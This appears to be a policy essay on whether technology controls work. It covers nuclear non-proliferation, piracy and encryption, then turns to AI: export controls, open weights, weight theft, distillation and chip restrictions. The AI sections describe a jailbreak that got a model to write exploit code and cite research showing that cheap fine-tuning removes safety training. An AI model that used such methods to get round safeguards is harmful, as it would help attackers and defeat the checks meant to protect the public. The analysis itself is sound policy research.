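Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons. North Korea joined, broke the rules and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. This is a good record, but it overstates the treaty's effect, because countries that didn't want a bomb had little reason not to sign.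 The treaty probably helped most by reassuring them that their neighbours weren't building one either.

Supplier countries were slower to act. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters then agreed on common restrictions. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan used gaps in these restrictions to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The French government had also helped Israel directly, and the Chinese government had helped Pakistan. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of the inspection system.

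The political scientist John Mueller credits efforts to control proliferation with only "modest success" and emphasises the weapons' limited appeal. This seems right for most of the countries once listed as likely to get a bomb, since they made little or no effort to do so. It fits South Korea and Taiwan less well, because outside pressure stopped work already under way there. The claim that a determined actor can get the technology does hold for governments. North Korea got the bomb despite being poor and isolated, because it was prepared to accept almost any hardship.

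### Warnings that prompt a response

Some predictions are self-defeating because they prompt people to prevent what was predicted. Kennedy's warning may have been one, but he had started to act before he gave it. Bundy (1962), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*, records that four months earlier Kennedy had authorised talks with the Soviet Union on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The warning was part of a campaign for a policy he already had. The test ban that his government signed in August 1963 also did little to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, because it allowed underground tests, such as India's in 1974.

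A report to President Lyndon Johnson in early 1965, a few months after China's first nuclear test, is a clearer example. His Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and that a decision by India or Japan to build a bomb would probably set off a chain reaction. It recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, American assurances to India and Japan, stronger inspections, and economic penalties that the president could impose quickly. The committee admitted that these measures might fail, but judged that "even partial success would be worth the costs". The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

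The committee and Seed both predicted that others would go ahead, but the committee argued for making it harder for them to do so, while Seed used the prediction to argue that he should be left alone.

Their forecasts also have to be judged differently. Kennedy predicted what would happen "unless we are successful". The United States then made a serious effort, so the small number of nuclear states doesn't show that he was wrong. It doesn't show that the effort worked either, because many of the countries he worried about may never have wanted a bomb. To credit the policy, we need cases like South Korea, where a government started a weapons program and then stopped under pressure.

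Seed's prediction had no such condition, since he said that there was no way to stop science. His publicity prompted politicians to call for bans, but that doesn't excuse his prediction, because he had claimed that bans would make no difference. He could still turn out to be right about the cloning itself, since he set no deadline, whereas *Wired* set one and its prediction failed, whatever the reason.

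This way of judging forecasts favors people who give warnings, because they can always say that their warnings prevented the disaster. They should have to name the countries that would otherwise have gone ahead and explain what stopped each one. Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. According to Yusuf, inflated estimates of Soviet strength helped persuade Truman to begin a large military build-up in 1950, and later ones helped justify a much bigger American arsenal than deterrence required. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the shared expectation of proliferation has also narrowed the policies experts consider, so that they mostly propose doing the same things faster or more forcefully.

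## How often the claims held and which interventions worked

In nearly all seven cases, somebody got the technology despite the rules, but the rules usually changed how many people got it or how soon.

The table scores one prominent claim about each technology. The access claim held if at least one person or government got a working version despite the rules. The effect claim failed if a reasonable comparison suggests that rules noticeably changed use, cost or harm for at least a year. The effect claim is untested if no evidence separates the effect of the rules from the effects of technical difficulty or weak demand. An asterisk marks a score that a reasonable person could dispute.

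| Technology | Claim | Access claim | Effect claim | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing | Nobody can patch copyright law to cover digital works (Barlow, 1994) | Held | Failed* | Usually months, two years or more in France* |
| Cryptography | Stopping encryption is like legislating the tides (Zimmermann, 1996) | Held | Failed* | About 40 years* |
| Internet | Controlling it is like nailing Jell-O to the wall (Clinton, 2000) | Held | Failed | Over 20 years in China, and continuing |
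| Printed guns | Gun reform is pointless if anyone can download a gun (Wilson, 2018) | Held | Failed* | Days for the files; continuing for guns in England and Wales |
| CRISPR kits | "You can't regulate these things" (Roberts, 2017) | Held* | Untested | Unknown |
| Human cloning | "Cloning is inevitable" (Seed, 1998) | Failed* | Untested | No confirmed clone in 28 years, for unclear reasons |
| Nuclear weapons | No country able to build a bomb has resisted (Healey, 1960) | Held* | Failed | About 50 years in South Korea |

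File sharing is the hardest case to judge, because only the French gains are known to have lasted more than six months. A reader who doubts the French study would conclude that the effect claim held.

Whether controls on cryptography count as a success depends on the starting date. Diffie and Landau counted from the Second World War and credited the controls with forty successful years. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) considers only the 1990s and concludes that the American effort collapsed within five years. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* also puts encryption and file sharing among the less successful attempts at control, because code crossed borders easily and people still share files. Those reasons concern whether people kept access to the technology more than what effect the controls had.

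Wilson's claim was about gun control as a whole, and England and Wales still have very few shootings. The narrower claim that rules on kits and files don't change how many people make guns is untested, since California's figures have too many other explanations. The access score for CRISPR kits is generous, since Roberts's injection had no known benefit. Seed set no deadline, so "not yet" would also be a fair score. Only governments have obtained the bomb. Healey's remark about it described the past, so the remark barely counts as a prediction.

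### What seven cases can prove

By these scores the effect claim failed in five of seven cases, or in four if we use the narrower claim about guns. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Four out of seven is 57%, but *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions* (Faust, 1990) gives an exact 95% interval of 18.4% to 90.1% for that result. If the true rate were 18.4%, four or more failures in seven would occur only 2.5% of the time, and four or fewer would be equally rare if it were 90.1%.

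Five out of seven gives an interval of 29% to 96%, and even seven out of seven would put the lower limit at only 59%. A margin of ten percentage points either way would require nearly 100 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample and independent of each other, and neither is true. The sample consists of technologies for which people argued loudly that control was futile. They were most likely to argue this where control looked difficult, which probably tilts the sample in favour of the claims. The cases also share people and arguments. Barlow made the claim about both copyright and the internet, and Defense Distributed reused the cryptographers' argument that code is speech. Giving each technology a single score hides differences between interventions. File sharing alone involved several kinds of rule, some of which worked for a while and some of which did almost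 nothing.

### Lists of failures and lists of restraint

A larger sample would help only if the cases were selected without regard to their outcomes, and most existing collections overrepresent either claims that held or claims that failed.

The writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology by a nation, religion or culture in the past 1,000 years and found about 40. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, he concluded that bans only postpone a technology and that they have become shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that had ended. A ban that began ten years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than ten years, so recent bans would look short even if nothing had changed. Kelly acknowledged that it is much harder to say whether bans work while they last.

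Maas instead listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, noting that many still needed a lot of analysis, and gave subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case might transfer to AI. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, which draws on the list, gives examples including Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which nobody built, and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and that it offers no reliable blueprint.

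The collections differ even on basic facts. Maas says Japan's ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns lasted 250 years, while Kelly says it lasted a century.

The research group AI Impacts looked for a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. It investigated geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists another 11 cases that it considered plausible but had not investigated.

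AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. The biggest uncertainty is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue those technologies. For example, faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives during the pandemic, but it is unclear how much of that benefit Pfizer or Moderna could have turned into profit.

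Both projects collected cases of restraint, so we can't infer how common restraint is from the length of their lists. We would also have to count the technologies that governments tried and failed to restrain.

Some of the cases may not involve restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Critics find it much more plausible that the batteries were poor, and point out that batteries have improved enormously since 1990. Others reply that the explanations are hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly on account of their short range, and more popular cars would have attracted more investment in batteries. Even if they are right, a regulator could copy very little from this case. Airships, which AI Impacts lists as a case but has not investigated, may not involve restraint either.

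Barnett and colleagues, whose company wants to automate entire jobs, object instead that a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, is easy to hold back. They think the real test is a technology with unique and immediate advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but they think one generation is too short to tell, since cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. They are probably right that substitutes matter, but nuclear weapons are an odd example, because by Maas's count most of the programmes that governments started or considered never produced a weapon.

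### Preventing an invention and preventing its spread

Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out AI Impacts' case studies, has argued that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Leading research tends to happen in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere, while a country copying an existing technology has designs to follow and knows that it works. Another reason, according to Sandberg, is that researchers mostly work openly and depend on funding and reputation, so a ban affects them more than it affects criminals.

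Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home fits this view. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes how smugglers got machines, blueprints and skilled workers out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans as futile. But the smuggling shows only that other countries got access to the technology, and they might have industrialised faster without the bans.

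The seven cases give Heninger's distinction weak support. Human cloning is the only case in which nobody is known to have used the technology, but cloning a person was very difficult and, as Sandberg emphasises, few people wanted it. The other cases were mostly about the spread of a technology, and rules slowed it in several of them. Cryptography showed the opposite pattern, where the NSA failed to stop academics from publishing their research, but export controls held back products based on it for another two decades.

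Invention and spread are also hard to separate. AI Impacts found that from about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. The plants stayed expensive, which discouraged people from building more.

The durations in the table seem to depend more on how badly people want the technology and on what each new user needs, which is far more for building a bomb than for copying a song. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that containing a dangerous AI model after training would be substantially harder than restricting the training, because it would mean restricting all the hardware that could run the model.

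### Where rules act

Sandberg concludes that bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. But governments have also had some success with technologies that meet none of these conditions, by choosing a better place to intervene.

| Where the rule acts | Best-supported case | When it stopped working |
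|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb | The government was willing to pay almost any price |
| Suppliers | Closing Megaupload raised digital film revenue | Others could cheaply rebuild what the police had closed |
| Intermediaries | Blocking 53 sites in Britain increased visits to paid services | Courts blocked only one site, and users knew others |
| Defaults in mass products | Most American browser users had weak encryption because it was the easy download | People began to care about security |
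| Liability | *Grokster* led to a court order disabling LimeWire | The company sold a general-purpose service |
| Professional norms | Few scientists published on geoengineering before 2006 | A prominent scientist broke the taboo |
| Legal alternatives | Piracy of NBC's programmes rose when they left iTunes | The paid service cost too much or lost the content |

The evidence is strongest for acting against suppliers and intermediaries and for offering legal alternatives, because economists could measure behaviour before and after a change. But nearly all of it concerns films and music. Controls on physical inputs have mattered far more, and their effects are much harder to measure. Sandberg points out that the general secrets of the atomic bomb got out anyway, and that restricting materials and key components worked partly because governments backed it with political pressure.

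A newer study complicates the explanation for suppliers. In November 2015, Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited pirate site, which, like kino.to in Germany, only linked to films stored elsewhere. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) tracked 2,557 internet users for three months before and after the closure. They estimated that the site's users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites and 6% more visits to Netflix. So closing a site that only links to films can help legal sellers, even though pirates can easily replace it. The result may have differed in Germany because Netflix didn't open there until 2014, three years after the police closed kino.to.

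Blocks by internet providers have had mixed results since the British ones. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that legal viewing rose 8.1% and 3.1% after two rounds of blocking in India, and 5.2% after one in Brazil, although the blocks also sent people to other pirate sites. But a study by another team, covered in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, found that blocking reduced piracy without significantly increasing the use of paid services. A regulator who wants less piracy and a film studio that wants more customers could therefore judge the same block differently.

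Payment companies are another useful intermediary. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without banning online gambling itself. Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans, though some people still got round it. In 2007, Kerr counted online gambling among the law's failures, but that may have been too soon to see the effect.

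Rules on defaults can also fail to cover the next product. Sandberg describes how the music industry got restrictions on consumer digital tape recorders, which it feared people would use for piracy. Within about a decade, people were copying CDs on their computers instead.

Liability was already limited before *Cox*. According to TechSpot, the Supreme Court found Sony's Betamax video recorder lawful in 1984 because it had significant uses that didn't infringe copyright. The effect of liability is also harder to evaluate than that of a site block. The order against LimeWire showed that a court could disable a popular program, but not that its users then copied less music.

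Professional norms can depend on very few people. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Growing alarm about the climate may explain some of the increase, but a jump that large suggests the norm had held back a lot of work. Small advocacy groups still managed to stop experiments, so fieldwork was harder to restart than publishing.

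Legal alternatives have to stay cheap and convenient. In the Brazilian study, students and unemployed people were less likely than others to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price. In *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026), MUSO, which sells data on piracy, counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, 14.2% fewer than in 2024. But in its report on 2024, MUSO said television piracy was still growing because viewers increasingly need several subscriptions to watch everything they want.

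## Controls on the spread of AI models and chips

The most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, can spread in several ways. A developer can run a model on its own computers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Thieves can copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. A competitor can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or develop the same ability independently. All of these routes depend on advanced chips.

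| Route | What the user gets | What a rule can reach | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers | The developer and its cloud partners | Yes, within hours |
| Published weights | A permanent copy | The decision to publish, and companies that run copies for others | No |
| Stolen weights | A permanent copy | The developer's security | No, but the thief may keep the copy secret |
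| Distillation | An imitation, usually weaker | Accounts with the stronger model's developer | No |
| Independent reinvention | A rival model | Mainly chips | No |
| Chips | The means to train and run models | Manufacturers, exporters and data centres | Only for rented chips |

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

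Three days later, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. It was the first time the United States had used export controls on an AI model.

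Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon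 usable.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the ban did not deprive anyone of this particular ability. Another jailbreak might still have exposed more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one that works broadly.

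The government lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 18 days offline.

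In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

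### What the order showed about enforcement and cost

This control worked almost completely for 18 days because only Anthropic and a few cloud companies were running the models, all of them had a great deal to lose by disobeying, and nobody else had a copy. The access claim seems to have been false for Fable 5 during those days, though it was never false for songs or gun files.

But the order was aimed at foreigners, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. An internet address often shows which country a user is in, as in the Yahoo case, but not the user's citizenship. Asking every customer for a passport would solve only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people use a model through another company's product, which sends requests to the developer automatically. Each of those companies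 would also have to check its own users' nationality.

The June 26 list was more practical because it approved whole organisations, regardless of their employees' nationalities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A list works well for a few hundred companies, but it would be much harder to run for a product meant for the general public.

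The order's legal basis was also uncertain. When people use a hosted model, they send questions and get answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that US export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope, and that being able to use a technology doesn't normally count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government withdrew it. Anthropic's compliance is therefore good evidence that the government can get a hosted model turned off quickly, but weaker evidence that it could keep one off if the developer fought the order in court.

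The burden fell largely on people who posed no threat. Customers lost a product without warning, and organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws lost access to it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The new filter continues to affect legitimate users, since Anthropic says it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

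Foreign suppliers tried to profit from the ban. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this release and launches in Brazil and Japan as responses to the ban. A company can bring a launch forward by a few days, but it can't train a model overnight, so the ban probably affected the timing and advertising of these models more than their supply.

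Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, reportedly rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the 18-day order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so their choices are weak evidence of what a bank or a ministry will do. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues more generally in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that buyers who can't rely on American technology turn to alternatives, even if they are worse.

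Anthropic itself seems to have recovered well. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central forecast of the company's market value, about $1.1 trillion, though very bad outcomes were more likely until the government lifted the ban. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many attacks the ban prevented, so these harms can't be compared with that benefit.

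### Published weights

Anthropic could improve Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once because it ran every copy. A developer that publishes weights gives up this option. It can release a safer version later, but users can keep running the old one without the developer's help. They can also remove the safeguards from their copies. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

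The largest models are still somewhat hard to run, because they don't fit on a home computer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold it, but a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most people therefore use large open-weight models through a hosting company, which a government can regulate. A determined user can avoid the hosting company by renting a server, typically for tens of dollars an hour.

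The US government came closest to controlling model weights with the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, also added a control on some unpublished model weights. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

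The rule exempted open weights because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered less as open models improved. This was a sensible way to account for foreign availability, which was not considered when munitions law covered encryption. Oddly, though, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre but could publish them worldwide without one.

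The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule two days before companies had to comply on May 15, 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, and removed the export category for model weights. The United States therefore has no general export control on weights, whether open or closed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish more of them. Officials can still write to a single company, as they did in June.

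The risk an open-weight model adds depends on how far it trails the best closed models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months, using a combined score from many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models as a whole had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and in late 2026 they were still some months behind the best closed models. Benchmarks can understate the gap, because developers sometimes tune their models to do well on popular tests.

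If open-weight models lag Fable 5 by three to seven months, one of similar ability should appear between September 2026 and January 2027. A ban on a hosted model can't delay foreign access to similar ability by much more than that lag, however well the government enforces it.

People misuse open-weight models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a single dark web forum in 2023 and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law on child abuse images. It found that offenders were using open image generators they could run on their own computers, where no company could see or block what they made.

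Evidence on cyberattacks is newer and harder to interpret. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but used no new methods, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. It didn't say how many of the attackers used open models. The resold access also shows that some people get around the controls on hosted models, although a developer can still close a stolen account, whereas it can't disable a downloaded model.

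### Stolen weights

Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights as a torrent. The leak was easy because Meta had already sent copies to many people. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model whose weights the company had kept to itself.

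In the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a hardware flaw. They thought that protecting weights from the most capable governments would take years of work and help from the developer's own government.

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them. A thief sending out 100 megabytes a second could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three hours. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take more than eleven days, which gives security staff much more time to notice. The limit would interfere little with normal use, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

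A stolen model would not necessarily spread widely. Unlike a song, it would not be held by thousands of customers who might leak it, and a government that stole it would want to keep it from its rivals. But a criminal group might sell or publish the weights, which would then be as hard to recall as any other released weights.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

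On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had said that February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

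That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A developer that looks at accounts one by one would struggle to tell them from ordinary ones, so it has to look for groups of accounts with similar questions or shared payment details. It can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. These measures make distillation harder and should catch careless companies, but a developer that sells answers to the public can't stop customers from saving them.

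Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

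Anthropic's figures fit the second view somewhat better. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for only about 150,000. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the amount used to train Kimi K2.

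This doesn't settle the matter, because a small number of excellent examples can improve a model a lot in the last stages of training. The companies may also have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic never found. But distillation needs a strong model to start from, and the Chinese companies had to build that themselves. If developers cut off most distillation and the Chinese companies fall further behind, the American official's view will look more plausible. But chip controls have also become stricter since November, so it will be harder to tell which change caused the companies to fall behind.

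Distillation also gives the government a better argument that access to a hosted model amounts to an export, if customers can extract the model's abilities by asking it questions. Harvard Law Review's essay finds the argument weak, because export rules don't treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can reconstruct the code from the program with a lot of work.

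### Chips as a chokepoint

Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy them. Each one has to be made in a factory, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In this respect, chips are much more like enriched uranium than encryption software, although companies sell them by the million for ordinary commercial uses.

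The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits repeatedly. In January 2026, for example, the government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the H200 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, Graylin and Rosenwasser report.

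Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls failed because Chinese models came closer to American ones while the controls were in force. But the gap might have closed faster without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Graylin and Rosenwasser may still be right that the controls pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently and to develop their own, which would offset some of the controls' effect over time.

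Smugglers evade the controls too. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on reported cases, court records and guesses about the amount of undetected smuggling. The median is substantial, but smaller than the roughly 200,000 chips that one American company, xAI, had at a single site by early 2025. The Financial Times later found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had entered China in three months of 2025, and that the newest servers sold there for about 50% more than in the United States.

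Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company could rent them abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, selling the chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent had required a licence, even if the chips stayed outside China. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. The diffusion rule was meant to close this gap, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that dropping the rule appeared to reopen the gap.

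On November 19, 2026, the US government moved to control rented access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The data centre rule also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social networks.

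Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a large amount of computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer needs. At 40% of their top speed, which is fairly typical in training, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that the diffusion rule used to define an advanced model.

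A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so they would have to be separate. This would work reasonably well for running a finished model for customers, since each request can go to a different data centre, but poorly for training a model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

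Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who their customers are and who owns them, and front companies will fool some data centres. Those that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot could have reasons to exaggerate the delay, to get the rule changed, or to understate it, to attract investors. If the forecast is about right, the rule would slow Moonshot considerably without stopping it, which would contradict the claim that controls have no effect.

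### Reinvention and falling costs

A competitor can also work out the methods for itself, without another developer's weights or its models' answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and explained how it had trained the model. Some people suspected DeepSeek of distillation, but OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek can't simply have copied it. The knowledge that something is possible, and roughly how, spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. A government can do little about any of these without damaging its own research, so it is left with controlling chips.

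Chip controls become less effective over time because training a model with a given ability takes less and less money and computing. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford to train such a model, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the access effect. The same improvements also let each developer do more with its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first, while everyone else reaches them later.

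If an ability costs *B* times what a developer can afford, and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, we can estimate that the cost barrier will last *t* = ln *B* / ln *r* years.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of running models to achieve a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a task costs $1 million in computing today, a criminal group with $1,000 could afford it in ln 1000 / ln 13, or about 2.7, years.

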